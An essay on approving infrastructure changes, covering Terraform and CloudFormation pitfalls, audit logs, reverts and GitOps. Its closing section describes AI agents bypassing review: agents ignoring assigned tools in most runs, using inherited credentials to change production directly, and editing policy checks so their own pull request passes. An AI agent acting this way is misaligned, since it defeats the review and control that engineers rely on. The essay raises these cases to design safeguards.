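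The engineer can show the reviewer these side effects by listing in the request what depends on the deleted item, such as the objects in a namespace or the databases that use a key. The engineer may not think to do this, so an organisation would do better to have a program add the list to every request that deletes a namespace, a resource definition or a key.

### Values that nobody wrote

When a description omits a setting, the platform or the tool chooses a value. If a CloudFormation template does not specify whether a new RDS database is publicly accessible, the default depends on the network setup, which may be in a different file. Commands have the same weakness, because the platform also chooses a value for an omitted option.

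Defaults can also affect when an approved edit takes effect. CloudFormation applies changes to an RDS database immediately unless the template specifies otherwise. According to OpenFabr's copy of the documentation, Terraform's provider waits by default for the next maintenance window. A reviewer who expects a restart during the maintenance window may therefore approve a change that restarts the database immediately.

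Applying a change immediately also applies any changes that are already waiting. Suppose a colleague approves a database upgrade on Monday, scheduled for Sunday's maintenance window. On Wednesday, a reviewer approves a small change to the same database, to be applied immediately. RDS will carry out the upgrade on Wednesday too, although the second request does not mention it.

The effect of an omission can change over time. If a template omits the firewall groups for a new read replica, the replica inherits them from the original database. At the next template update, CloudFormation resets the replica's groups to the default because the template contains no value. The reviewer of that update may be looking at an unrelated edit.

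Writing out a default value in a template can lead CloudFormation to treat a database as needing replacement. In *Can't push updates due to Cloudformation RDS template change*, a user of Convox, a platform that generates CloudFormation templates, was releasing a minor change to application code that had nothing to do with the database. The new template set encryption to "false" where the old one had left it out. The database was already unencrypted, yet CloudFormation treated the added line as a change that required replacement. It refused to continue only because the database had a custom name.

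Terraform would probably have planned no change here, since it compares the configuration with its record of the real database. It can have the reverse problem, where a value changes without anyone meaning to change it. In *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, a user made a minor change that did not touch the database and got a plan to destroy and recreate the database. The plan gave the user a chance to notice the problem, and the only cause they could find was that encryption had changed from false to true. A changed default in shared code could have this effect, but the thread does not show that it did.

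### Where a reviewer can see each effect

| Effect | Edit to the desired state | Computed plan | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement that empties a database | One changed value | Shows the replacement, but not the loss of contents | Show the copying and deletion, but not a forgotten step |
| Deletion by omission | Missing lines, whose meaning depends on the tool and its settings | Shows the deletion | Does not arise, because a deletion needs a command |
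| Index shift | One missing item | Shows every object affected | Does not arise if the command names the object |
| Outage between two good states | Hidden | Mostly hidden, apart from the order within a replacement | Visible in the order of the steps |
| Cascade | Hidden | Shows only objects that the tool manages | Usually hidden |
| Platform default | Hidden | Often visible, if the tool knows the value | Hidden |

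The computed plan shows deletions and replacements most clearly, while commands best show the order of changes. For the encryption change, a reviewer should ask for both the plan and the list of steps. Cascades need a separate check whichever form the request takes.

### Guards that refuse to delete

If an object is marked `prevent_destroy`, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy it, including a plan to replace it, even if the reviewer doesn't notice the problem. This setting saved the forum user's database.

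The guard is part of the object's description, however, so it blocks an unexpected replacement but not the deletion that follows when someone removes the whole description, guard included. The setting has to be a literal true or false, so a team that uses one template for test and production cannot use a variable to turn the guard on only in production. HashiCorp advises using the guard sparingly because it makes some legitimate changes impossible. In the forum case, the error message listed disabling the guard as one way to continue, and an engineer in a hurry might do that. A reviewer who sees that edit should ask what Terraform is about to destroy.

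RDS has its own deletion protection, which is set on the real database and so stays on if someone removes the database's description from Terraform. It also blocks a delete command from a person or an agent. It is off by default, according to OpenFabr's copy of the documentation. Anyone with sufficient permissions can turn it off, and AWS's *RDS Database Stack* describes a way to do so outside the template. It protects only the database as a whole, so a program with the right password can still delete every order in it.

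Deletion protection may also take effect too late. In Terraform's default order, it blocks the change while the shop still has its working database. CloudFormation deletes the old database last, so the protection would probably preserve the old data, but the website would already have switched to an empty database. A stack policy, a CloudFormation rule that can forbid the replacement itself, is the better guard there.

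Argo CD can require a second approval before deleting an object. If an engineer marks the object with `Prune=confirm`, a sync that would prune it waits for someone to confirm. `Delete=confirm` works similarly for deleting a whole application, and Argo CD recommends confirmation for namespaces. In Argo CD's design proposal, the sync pauses before it deletes any of the application's objects. The proposal also calls for confirmation to be as painless as possible, which is convenient for developers but makes it easier to confirm a deletion without reviewing it.

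These options restrict only Argo CD, so someone with the right credentials can still delete a marked object with kubectl. If an engineer marks the checkout program but not its namespace, deleting the namespace also deletes the program without a confirmation, because Kubernetes, not Argo CD, deletes the namespace's contents. The namespace needs its own mark, and few people should hold credentials that can delete it directly.

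## What the record shows afterwards, and how a change is undone

Suppose the shop's checkout failed for an hour one Thursday night in October, and in November an auditor wants to know what changed that week. The auditor has three questions and needs different records to answer them.

| Question | If the shop approves desired states | If the shop approves commands |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone authorize? | Repository history and pull request approvals | The request, and any prompts the user accepted |
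| What did people and programs do? | The controller's sync records and API logs | Shell transcripts and API logs |
| What is true now? | The live system, and a drift report comparing it with the description | The live system |

A repository is a good record of how a change was authorized. GitHub's *Applying GitOps principles to your operations* describes how the company keeps its employees' access permissions in a repository. Anyone reviewing a permission can see who changed it and when, and if the change came through a pull request, they can often see the discussion and approvals too. The analyst firm RedMonk argues that much compliance work consists of reconstructing who did what, and that GitOps keeps this record as a matter of course. The approvals are usually stored by the hosting service, not in Git itself, so an archived copy of the repository may lack them.

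### Following one commit into the logs

Suppose Maria opens the pull request that releases version 2.5 of the website, and Jonas approves it. Argo CD, with automated sync on, then applies it to the cluster. The shop's records might look like this:

| Time | Record | Account shown | Link to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Approval of pull request 214 | Jonas | |
| 14:05 | Merge commit `7e41c09` | Maria | Pull request number |
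| 14:07 | Argo CD event: sync to `7e41c09` succeeded | None, because the sync was automatic | Commit hash |
| 14:07 | Kubernetes audit log: patch to deployment `web` | `argocd-manager` | Only the time and the object |
| 14:07 | Kubernetes audit log: new copies created | Kubernetes' own controllers | Object names |

The sync event is the only record that connects the repository to the cluster. Argo CD's *Security* warns that Git history may not match events in the cluster one to one, because one user might make several commits and another might sync them all later. When a person starts the sync, the event also shows that person's account. But Kubernetes deletes these events after an hour by default, so the shop has to export them if it wants to read them in November.

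The audit log records requests to the cluster's API server. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the server logs nothing unless an administrator supplies a policy. At the basic level, the log would show that `argocd-manager` patched `web`, but not that the version changed to 2.5. Higher levels add the request and the resulting object.

Even a detailed log can have gaps. If the server sends its log entries to an outside service, by default it buffers up to 10,000 and drops entries when the buffer overflows. A stricter setting rejects a request if the server fails to log its arrival, but then a logging fault can block an urgent repair.

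### Where the trail breaks

The link between the sync event and the patch is the weakest. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* lists the fields of an audit entry, which include the account, the network address and the object, but no commit, author or approver, so the auditor has to match the two records by time. If Argo CD corrected drift in the same deployment a minute later, that patch would appear under the same account.

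Terraform users have a similar problem with CloudTrail, Amazon's log of API requests. If every Terraform run uses one shared role, the log entry contains that role and a session name, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, but neither has to identify a person. An administrator can require a "source identity", a piece of text that stays the same for the whole session, even if the session switches to another role. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, Amazon does not control what the text contains, so the organization has to control who supplies it. CloudTrail also omits the source identity when an AWS service acts on an employee's behalf.

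A source identity can have up to 64 characters, and a full Git commit hash usually has 40. A pipeline that starts a new session for each Terraform run could use the approved commit's hash as the source identity, so that the hash appears in the log entries for that run. This would not work for a controller that applies many commits in one session.

A bot can also commit changes to the repository that no person approved. Argo CD Image Updater commits new image versions directly to the branch that Argo CD follows, normally with Argo CD's own credentials. The history then shows a commit for version 2.6, although a person approved at most the rule that the bot follows.

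Argo CD's *Source Hydrator* describes a beta feature that renders templates and commits the results, by default under the name "Argo CD". An automated job can record the original author and commit in labelled lines in its own commit message, and the feature copies that information into a file beside the rendered objects. These lines are optional, and their reliability depends on the job that writes them.

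Even when the record is complete, floating references can prevent an auditor from reproducing what was deployed. If the description uses a remote base without a fixed version, an auditor who renders commit `7e41c09` in November gets November's base, not October's. Argo CD's *Best Practices* and Red Hat (2025) both recommend fixed versions. A Helm version range such as `1.2.*` causes the same problem. Argo CD's *Tracking and Deployment Strategies* says that parameters set in Argo CD itself override those in Git, so the repository may never have contained the value that Argo CD applied. Committing the rendered objects at the time of the change preserves a much better history, as Argo CD's documentation points out.

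Changes made outside the repository leave no trace in it. When the engineer on call raised the checkout program's memory limit, the repository still showed the old limit, which was the one someone had authorized but no longer the one in use. If self-healing then restored the old limit, only the API log would show that it had changed.

Long (2022), in *Does the GitOps emperor have no clothes?*, argues that people should investigate such drift before software erases it. Long also complains that there is no simple way to find out what was running on a particular Thursday night. A Kubernetes audit log at the highest level of detail could provide much of the answer. An auditor would need the last stored version of each object before that time, so the logs would have to go back to each object's last change. Few organisations are likely to keep that much.

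### Searching the history

Other critics say that Git history is hard to search even when it is complete. Sándor (2020), in *GitOps*, accepts that it helps show what happened to an environment. But finding every deployment of a particular application requires a text search through old versions of files, which Sándor calls difficult and error-prone. A commit may deploy several applications or change only a minor setting. Codefresh's *The pains of GitOps 1.0* lists other questions that are hard to answer from Git history, such as how long a feature spent in testing and what share of deployments had to be rolled back.

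Sándor proposes instead a service that stores descriptions and approvals in a database, with the same kind of agent applying them to the cluster. This would make searching easier, but Sándor concedes that it would cost much more to build. Codefresh and Long's company, Kosli, both sell tools in this area, so they have a commercial interest in these complaints.

Teams that use GitOps can remove some of the difficulty by organising the repository better. The Argo CD project recommends keeping configuration in a separate repository, so that ordinary code changes do not clutter the history. If that repository also holds the rendered objects in one directory per application, the auditor can list the commits that changed the website's image without searching every template.

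That list still leaves out failed and delayed deployments, because Git doesn't record them. The shop could answer most of the critics' questions by saving each sync event's application, commit, time and result in a small database. This seems more proportionate than replacing Git.

### When an agent used the shell

An AI agent that runs commands can leave a more detailed record than a controller does, because its transcript can contain every command and its output, in order. But auditors have difficulty working out what the agent was trying to do and whether anyone had authorized it.

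Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why the checkout is slow. The transcript shows that the agent read a log, found a full disk, deleted a directory of old exports and restarted the checkout program. An auditor can see that the exports were deleted, but not whether the engineer expected any deletions. If a standing rule allowed the delete command, the only other evidence of authorization is the original request, which was to find the cause. If the agent deleted files by running `make clean`, the transcript may not show which ones.

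GitHub provides more context for changes that its Copilot agent makes to a repository. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each of these commits lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. It also links to the session log, which includes the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. This helps an auditor, but the co-author may not have reviewed the result, and the agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain its actions.

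When an agent uses an engineer's credentials, its API calls can be indistinguishable from the engineer's. Amazon's managed MCP servers, which give agents a standard way to access cloud services, partly solve this problem. AWS says these servers mark each call they pass on, so an organisation's rules can treat agents differently from people. With one sign-in method, calls also carry a session identifier that links them to the sign-in. But an agent that runs Amazon's ordinary command-line tool bypasses these servers.

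*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when software turns an operation into separate API calls, the operation's purpose gets lost. The paper presents an early design for a system, CloudWeaver, that would store with each cloud resource a history of who started each operation and how and why the resource reached its current state. An auditor could then look up the purpose instead of guessing it, if the agent stated it accurately.

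### Writing outside changes back into the description

When someone has changed the system outside the repository for a good reason, the description has to be updated to include the change, or the next Terraform run may reverse it. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) presents NSync, a research system that reads CloudTrail entries, works out what changed, and edits the Terraform configuration to match.

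NSync first discards calls that only read information, along with repeated attempts and details such as timestamps. A language model then labels each remaining call as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment. A simpler program could mislabel calls by relying on their names. For example, `CreateTags` updates an existing resource, while `RunInstances` creates a server.

NSync next groups the calls by resource and keeps only their lasting effect. If somebody attached a disk, detached it and attached it again, one attachment remains. Calls to create a temporary server and then delete it leave nothing to add to the configuration.

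An AI agent uses this summary to edit the configuration. It can compare its edit with the live cloud through a read-only tool, review its own changes, and consult notes from earlier repairs to the same project. It cannot test the edit by applying it, because that could change the production system.

Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 cases built from five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. They changed the cloud by applying an altered configuration from a separate workspace, so the original configuration lacked the change but the researchers knew the right answer. In the largest project, the log for each case contained about 3,700 calls on average, of which only about eight changed anything.

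| | NSync | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 80% | 49% |
| At least one of three attempts correct | 97% | 71% |

Both agents used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The general-purpose agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the old configuration, which would have undone the change it was supposed to preserve. Terraform's normal plan makes this mistake more likely because it presents every outside change as something to reverse. On one of the projects, NSync's success rate over three attempts fell from 98% to 60% without its comparison tool.

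The 80% is the more useful figure for a production system, where nobody has an answer key to pick the correct attempt out of three. A newer model would probably do better. But the test cases may be easier than real drift, because Terraform made all the changes, and a person experimenting in a web console can leave a much messier trail.

For an auditor, the larger problem is that the intent NSync infers is the net change to the system, not the reason for it. Yang and colleagues treat every outside change as one to adopt, and leave telling wanted changes from unwanted ones to future work. If an intruder opened a network port, NSync could write the open port into the description, and a careless reviewer could approve it. The controller would then keep the port open.

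The edit also omits some of what the auditor most needs. NSync removes timestamps and account details as noise, and the edit would not show a server that an intruder created, used for an hour and deleted.

A description updated after the change shows what somebody later accepted, but not that anyone authorized the change when it happened. Git keeps the earlier versions, so the auditor can still see that Tuesday's description had the port closed, but the history would date the port's opening to Thursday. The shop could avoid this confusion by marking such edits as retrospective and including the time, account and identifier of the original API calls. It should also keep the raw log, since this summary can't replace it.

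The reviewer of a retrospective edit is also under more pressure than usual to approve it, because rejecting it means somebody has to reverse a change that is already live and may be keeping the system running.

### Undoing a change

If version 2.5 of the website has a serious fault, an engineer can revert the commit that released it. Git then adds a new commit that reverses the edit, and the controller brings back version 2.4. The history keeps both the mistake and the correction, and the revert can go through the same review as any other edit.

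Codefresh describes two other methods. An engineer can tell the controller to apply an older commit, which is fast but leaves the cluster different from the latest description. The controller can also apply the older commit and update the repository, but this requires write access that many teams would rather not give it. Long prefers an ordinary revert because developers already know how to do one.

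All three methods restore an earlier description *d*, but not the earlier state *s*. The controller starts from the current system and tries to move it to a state in *T*(*d*), which may include states the shop would find unacceptable. If the shop deleted a disk by mistake, reverting the edit creates a new, empty disk of the same size.

A revert can do more damage than the original edit. Suppose the shop has safely moved its orders to an encrypted database and updated the description to match. A week later, an engineer suspects that encryption is slowing the website and reverts the line to `storage_encrypted = false`. Terraform will plan to replace the database again, and the new one will be empty. The reviewer therefore needs to see the computed plan for a revert, even though the old description once worked.

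Other reverts don't fully undo a change. If one commit moves the website to a floating tag and another moves it back, neither restores the image that the tag pointed to last week. Reverting an edit that added a publicly accessible administration page leaves the page online if pruning is off.

Some effects are outside the description. If version 2.5 emailed 3,000 customers the wrong price, reinstalling version 2.4 does not recall the emails. If version 2.5 also changed the structure of the orders database, version 2.4 may no longer work with it. For example, version 2.5 might split the column `name` into `first_name` and `last_name` and delete the original. Version 2.4 still needs `name`, so reverting the release to fix a faulty website would leave the website unable to read its orders.

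The engineer can keep the option to revert such a change by spreading it over several releases. The first release adds the new columns and keeps the old column up to date. A later release deletes the old column once nobody expects to need the previous version. Reverting is fairly safe until that deletion.

Commands have no general equivalent of a revert, so somebody has to write the inverse of each one and run the inverses in reverse order. Renaming a file back is easy, but to undo "set the memory limit to 1,024", the engineer needs a record of the old limit. A deletion has an inverse only if someone kept a copy of the data, and sending an email has none.

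The inverse of a command can also be wrong by the time someone runs it. Suppose the shop has three servers and an engineer adds two. A colleague then removes one, which leaves four. If the engineer undoes the original command by removing two, the shop is left with two servers, one fewer than it started with. Reverting a description of the desired state from five servers to three would have produced three.

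Before approving a change, a reviewer should know whether it can be undone. The request should state how to undo each step, what data that requires, and which step makes undoing the change impossible. For the encryption change, that step is deleting the old database.

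## Operations that cannot be written as a desired state

Nobody can undo a restart either, and a restart has no natural place in a description of the desired state. Suppose the shop's checkout program gets stuck in a way that no health check detects, and restarting it would help. The description specifies three copies of version 2.5, and three copies would be running before and after a restart. A controller that compares the description with the cluster finds no difference, so it does nothing.

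In the earlier notation, a restart is a command *c* for which *s* and *c*(*s*) are both in *T*(*d*). A desired state describes a condition that holds over a period, whereas a restart is an event that happens at a moment. Kubernetes' *Custom Resources* lists practical signs that an interface is based on events. One sign is that the client tells the server to do something and waits for the answer. Another is that the operations do not fit naturally into creating, reading, updating and deleting.

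Restarts are also routine. Many programs read their settings from environment variables, which they receive only when they start. According to CNCF's *A production internals guide verified against Kubernetes 1.35 GA* (2026), someone has to restart such a program after every change to its settings, unless the team installs a tool that does it automatically.

| Event | What the description contains before and after | A condition that comes close |
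|---|---|---|
| Restart the checkout program | Three copies of version 2.5 | Every copy started after 14:00 |
| Fail over the orders database | One main copy and one standby | Copy B is the main one |
| Rotate a password | The name under which it is stored | The password is under 90 days old |
| Purge cached price pages | A cache of a certain size | No cached page dates from before 14:00 |
| Rerun last night's failed invoice job | A job that runs every night | Every order from yesterday has an invoice |
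| Take a dump of a program's memory | Nothing | A dump from after 14:00 exists |

The last column shows that adding a time or a name can often turn an event into a condition, if a tool can measure that condition. But this changes what the reviewer approves. "Copy B is the main one" stays in force after the failover, so if B breaks down next month and the standby takes over, a controller may try to make B the main copy again. The condition for the memory dump leaves out that the engineer needs the program's memory while it is stuck. A dump of a healthy copy an hour later would also satisfy it.

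### A restart disguised as an edit

Kubernetes treats the restart of a deployment as a new release. Nuri's *Rollout Restart Kubernetes Deployment from Java using YAKC* quotes source code showing that `kubectl rollout restart` writes the current time into an annotation, a free-form note, in the template for the program's copies. Because the template has changed, Kubernetes gradually replaces the copies.

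The shop can make the same edit through a pull request:

```
- kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt: "2026-11-02T09:15:00Z"
+ kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt: "2026-12-03T14:00:00Z"
```

A reviewer who knows the convention will recognize this edit as a restart. Kubernetes replaces the copies when the controller applies the edit, not at the date written in it. Any change to the text has this effect, so reverting the edit causes a second restart.

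An engineer who runs the command directly can also cause a second restart. Flux's *Frequently asked questions*, written for version 2.5, explains that Flux removes the annotation, which redeploys the copies. The engineer can prevent this by running the command under a special name that makes Flux keep the annotation. Flux's newer ignore rules should also help, but Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) warns that Flux will not apply a new value from Git to an ignored field while another controller owns it. A team that has Flux ignore the annotation may therefore no longer be able to restart the copies by pull request.

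Making the restart an edit also creates a permissions problem, because permission to restart a program normally includes permission to change its image. A policy that Hoffman submitted for a platform at Virginia Tech removes the timestamp before comparing the old and new deployments, so that ordinary users can restart a program but not edit the rest of its deployment.

Argo Rollouts, a Kubernetes add-on for gradual releases, expresses a restart as a desired state in which every pod is newer than a given time. Argo Rollouts' *Restarting Rollout Pods* describes the setting, `restartAt`, which makes the controller evict older pods a few at a time until none remain. Changing `restartAt` back to an earlier time should then have no effect, because every pod is already newer than that.

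Strimzi, a controller that runs Kafka on Kubernetes, treats its restart annotation as a request. Cloudera's *Rolling restart Kafka Connect workers* explains that Strimzi restarts the workers and then deletes the annotation. This works when a person adds the annotation by hand. If the annotation were in a repository, a self-healing GitOps controller would keep restoring it, and Strimzi would restart the workers each time.

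### Commands attached to a change

Argo CD can run a command as part of a sync. An engineer marks an object as a hook, and Argo CD starts it before, during or after the main changes, or when the sync fails. The object is usually a job that runs a program once. Argo CD's *Sync Phases and Waves* gives the example of a job that prepares a database before Argo CD applies the rest of the description.

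The hook's reviewer sees which program it starts, but often not what that program will do. In the database example, the job runs a file called `preload.sql`, whose contents are not in the job's description. People who review later edits may not see the hook at all, even though Argo CD runs it again on every full sync, including those triggered by self-healing or by a change to an unrelated part of the application.

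Suppose the shop marks a release with a hook that gives each of its 3,000 customers a €5 voucher. The reviewer approves €15,000 in vouchers. That evening somebody changes a memory limit by hand, self-healing starts a sync, and the hook gives out another €15,000. A typo fix the next morning triggers another sync, which brings the total to €45,000. The hook should check whether a customer already has this voucher before issuing one. Argo CD's documentation likewise requires hooks to be safe to run twice, and notes that most database migration tools meet this requirement because they record the changes they have already made.

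Argo CD skips hooks when someone syncs only selected objects. When a hook does run, Argo CD checks only whether its job reports success, so the release continues even if the job exits normally after leaving the database in the wrong state. If a long migration exceeds the sync's time limit, ending the sync does not stop what the job has already started.

Terraform has a similar feature called provisioners, which are scripts attached to a resource. OpenTofu, an open-source version of Terraform, also has them, and its *Provisioners* calls them a last resort. A plan cannot model what a provisioner will do, because a script can in principle do anything. The reviewer therefore has both a computed plan for the resource and an ordinary shell script to read.

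### Terraform actions

TechTarget reported that HashiCorp's co-founder Armon Dadgar, speaking at a conference in 2025, described the need to act on a resource when its definition hasn't changed. To meet this need, HashiCorp introduced actions in Terraform 1.14, which are operations that a provider's developers define in advance. HashiCorp's *Terraform actions* gives examples such as calling a function, clearing a cache in Amazon's content delivery network, and power-cycling a virtual machine.

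An engineer declares an action in the configuration and can then run it by name with the `-invoke` flag, in which case Terraform changes nothing else. Suppose the shop has corrected some prices and wants to purge the old pages from its cache. A shortened, invented plan might look like this:

```
Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy. Actions: 1 to invoke.

  # action.aws_cloudfront_create_invalidation.prices will be invoked
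    config {
        distribution_id = "SHOP-EXAMPLE"
        paths           = ["/prices/*"]
    }
```

The three zeros are correct because a purge changes no resource that Terraform records. The approver can see the operation and the pages it affects. The confirmation prompt is less helpful. In the example in HashiCorp's *Invoke actions with Terraform*, it includes the warning "There is no undo" but also describes the run as happening "without modifying real infrastructure", although the action calls a live function that puts a message in a real queue.

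The engineer can also attach an action to a resource, so that Terraform runs the action before or after creating or updating the resource. Version 1.16 added the same option for when Terraform destroys a resource, according to HashiCorp's release notes. Schmidt (2025), an engineer on Terraform's core team, explains that the plan lists an attached action under the resource that triggers it. According to HashiCorp's *Invoke an action*, an action set to run after updates also runs when Terraform corrects drift, so it can run even if nobody has edited the configuration.

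Terraform keeps no state for an action, so it cannot determine later whether the action still needs to run. Suppose Terraform creates a database, but the action to load the first tables fails. By default, Terraform stops with an error. At the next plan, the database already matches its description, so the creation trigger should not fire again, and someone has to invoke the action by hand. Schmidt cites such retries as a reason for making every action available from the command line.

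Another setting makes Terraform replace the resource on the next run if the action fails. That may be sensible for a new, empty database. But if the same trigger also runs after updates, a failed action could lead Terraform to propose replacing a database full of orders. The reviewer would at least see the replacement in the next plan.

A reviewer can learn much more from the names of some actions than from others. Purging a list of pages is a narrow operation, but `aws_lambda_invoke` calls any function the engineer names, and the plan shows the function's name and input but not its code. An action that runs an Ansible playbook, a file of administrative tasks, has the same weakness. The reviewer has to read the function or the playbook, just as a reviewer of `make clean` has to find out what "clean" means in that project.

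HashiCorp's *Manage Terraform actions* describes a page in the company's hosted service that lists who invoked each action, whether directly or through a trigger, and the result. The service tracks an action's status separately from the run's because an action can succeed in a run that fails. An auditor who looked only at successful runs could therefore miss a purge that took place.

### Requests kept in a repository

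GitHub's 2023 account of its access permissions opens with the question of whether a repository could be the source of truth for operational tasks. Its main example makes this possible by restating the task as a condition. "Give Maria access to the payroll system" becomes "Maria has access to the payroll system". This brings more of an organisation's work under pull requests, but it does not provide a way to request a cache purge.

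GitHub also describes teams whose platforms have no reconciling agent. They use an automated workflow to push the desired state to the system, so they lose built-in drift detection. A workflow that runs after a merge could also carry out one-off requests. An engineer at the shop would add a file to request a purge of the price pages, a colleague would approve it, and the workflow would run the purge. Git would hold the request, but the workflow would have to record the result.

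Crossplane, an open-source tool that manages cloud resources through Kubernetes, has an object type called Operation for tasks that cannot be written as a desired state. According to Crossplane's user guide, an Operation runs once to completion instead of continuously reconciling. Users can create Operations by hand, on a schedule, or in response to a change in another resource. Each scheduled run creates a new Operation, so a reviewer who approves a nightly database backup approves 365 Operations a year.

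A GitOps controller can repeat a one-off request. If an engineer deletes a finished Operation from the cluster but leaves its file in the repository, a self-healing controller will recreate the object, which would run the operation a second time. A second failover could interrupt sales, whereas a second backup would just take up disk space. It would be safer to keep one-off requests where no reconciling controller reads them, and have the program that carries them out record which ones it has finished.

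### A fixed verb with checked parameters

A named operation could be a fourth unit of approval, alongside commands, desired states and computed plans. Google advises designers of secure and reliable systems to avoid open-ended interactive interfaces and to build small functional ones, so that each user can have only the permissions a particular task needs. A restart might look like this:

`restart service=checkout cluster=production max_down=1`

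The parameters are typed, so the program accepts only certain values for each. If the shop has 12 services and 2 clusters, and allows 1 to 3 copies to be down at once, there are 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible requests. Engineers can test many of these in advance. The reviewer doesn't have to wonder which cluster somebody selected on a laptop or what the shell will do with an asterisk. The request also doesn't describe a lasting state, so no controller will try to enforce it later.

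The program can also check the system just before it acts. Let *v* be the verb, *x* the parameters and *g* the check. If *g*(*s*, *x*) is true, the program takes the system from state *s* to *c*ᵥ,ₓ(*s*); otherwise it refuses. For a failover to copy B, *g* could require B to have received all the latest orders. This would guard against the PostgreSQL operator's mistake of promoting a copy that had fallen behind. The reviewer approves *v* and *x*, and the program checks the part of *s* that may have changed since the approval.

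The command should also be idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. "Make copy B the main one" is safe to run twice if the program checks which copy is already the main one, but running "switch to the standby" a second time switches back.

The main drawback is that someone must build the operation before anyone needs it. Terraform's users can choose only from the actions that their providers offer. HashiCorp's *Terraform ephemeral resources, Waypoint actions, and more at HashiDays 2025* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in another product, where a platform team prepares restarts and rollbacks for developers to start themselves. An organisation will probably build operations for common tasks but lack the one it needs during its worst outage.

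Builders may then be tempted to add a `run_script` operation that takes a script as its parameter. This operation has a fixed verb and a typed parameter, but the reviewer must again read shell text. Narrow operations such as `restart` have a weaker version of the problem, because the reviewer trusts code that is not in the request. Changing that code, like upgrading a controller, alters what every later approval covers, so the change needs its own careful review.

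### Finding out what is wrong

An engineer investigating an outage mostly runs read-only queries. As with the AI agent described earlier, the next query depends on the result of the last one, so nobody can list them in advance. If the engineer needs 25 queries and waits ten minutes for a colleague to approve each one, the waiting alone takes more than four hours. Requiring a pull request for every query would also send reviewers a stream of harmless requests, which is how approval fatigue sets in.

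A read normally leaves the system as it was, so the reviewer has no resulting state to judge. The organisation still needs to decide who may see which data, but it can set permissions beforehand and log what people read. Those permissions need care because some operations used for reading can also change the system. The Kubernetes *Custom Resources* page gives "logs" and "exec" as examples of operations beyond creating, reading, updating and deleting. Engineers use both to inspect a system, but "logs" fetches a program's output while "exec" can run any command inside a container, so a read-only role should include "logs" and leave out "exec".

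Some diagnostic steps should be reviewed separately. Taking a memory dump can pause the program and fill a disk, and the dump can contain customers' passwords. A typed operation with a built-in size limit and encrypted destination works well for this. The engineer should take the dump before restarting the program, because a restart erases the memory that might explain the fault.

The shop is losing three orders a minute, so once the engineer knows that a restart will help, spending ten minutes on a pull request would lose another 30. The pull request would only change a timestamp. A second engineer could approve the typed restart command from a phone in far less time. If the investigation shows that the program needs more memory, the new limit belongs in the repository.

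A rule that every production operation needs a pull request therefore covers too much. It suits lasting changes such as the memory limit, but it slows down diagnosis and forces engineers to write restarts as edits. Engineers under pressure will also be tempted to bypass it with emergency credentials, which may leave a poorer record than a quick approval would have. The shop will still need a way to approve plain commands for unforeseen faults. Commands that come up for approval a second time are good candidates for the next typed operation.

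## AI agents that propose configuration instead of running commands

An AI agent can do most of the work on a lasting change without having the power to make it. Suppose an alert reports that the shop's checkout program keeps running out of memory:

1. The alert starts an agent, which reads the program's logs and memory use with read-only credentials.
2. The agent edits a separate copy of the description, called a branch, to raise the memory limit from 512 to 1,024 megabytes. It then opens a pull request that explains why.
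3. Automated checks run on the edit.
4. An engineer reads the edit and the results of the checks, and merges it.
5. Argo CD applies the new description to the cluster.
6. The agent reads the memory figures again and reports whether the crashes have stopped.

*GitOps for AI Agents* (DevToCash, 2026) recommends this arrangement because a team that uses GitOps has already built most of it for its engineers, and because the agent needs no credentials for the cluster. The agent can do without write credentials, but it still needs to read the live system. Gruntwork, which sells Terraform tools, points out that AI assistants edit configuration assuming it matches what is running. If an engineer had raised the memory limit to 2,048 by hand overnight, an agent that read only the repository would propose 1,024, which would halve the program's memory.

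An agent's read access also needs limits, because logs and variables can contain passwords. *Infrastructure as Code With AI Coding Agents* (Fee, 2026) distinguishes among tool servers that give an agent only documentation, those that let it read logs and variables, and those that let it start changes.

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) checks Terraform configuration in three steps. Validation catches settings that do not exist. Computing a plan catches references to missing resources or files. A policy check catches configuration that would work but breaks a written rule, such as one against publicly accessible databases. None of these steps would detect that the checkout program has a memory leak and will soon use up 1,024 megabytes as well.

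### What the agent must be unable to do

When an agent proposes configuration, nothing it writes takes effect until someone else merges it, provided the agent has no other way to change the system. Telling the agent to use pull requests is not enough to ensure this. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) assigned agents a particular set of tools, but the agents used those tools exclusively in only 6 of 21 runs. Prompting did not fix this, but removing the alternative did.

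An agent meant only to propose configuration can still run commands if an engineer starts it on a laptop. Ableidinger (2026), in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, notes that an agent started this way typically inherits everything its user can reach, including credentials in memory. It could then open a pull request for one change and use kubectl to make the next one directly. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) adds that command-line tools offer their full capability by default, while MCP connectors expose only declared operations. But a connector restricts the agent very little if the agent also has a shell and the engineer's credentials.

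The agent must also be unable to merge. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) presents KubeAstra, a tool for agents that repair Kubernetes systems. KubeAstra contains no code that merges a pull request, and an automated test checks that none is added. A repository rule that blocks merges from the agent's account is stronger, because it still works if the agent tries to merge with another tool.

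The checks need protection as well, since their files are often in the same repository as the configuration. Suppose a policy limits every program to 1,024 megabytes of memory. If a program needs 2,048, an agent could raise both the limit and the program's memory in one pull request, and the check would pass. A team can prevent this by always running the approved version of the checks and requiring their owner to approve any edit to them.

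A check blocks a merge only if someone has made it compulsory. Mikhalev (2026) warns in *AI Agent Governance* that one documented auto-merge setup merges changes even when their checks have failed. The job that computes a Terraform plan also needs read-only credentials. Terraform configuration can start an outside program during planning, so with write access an agent could change production before anyone approved the change.

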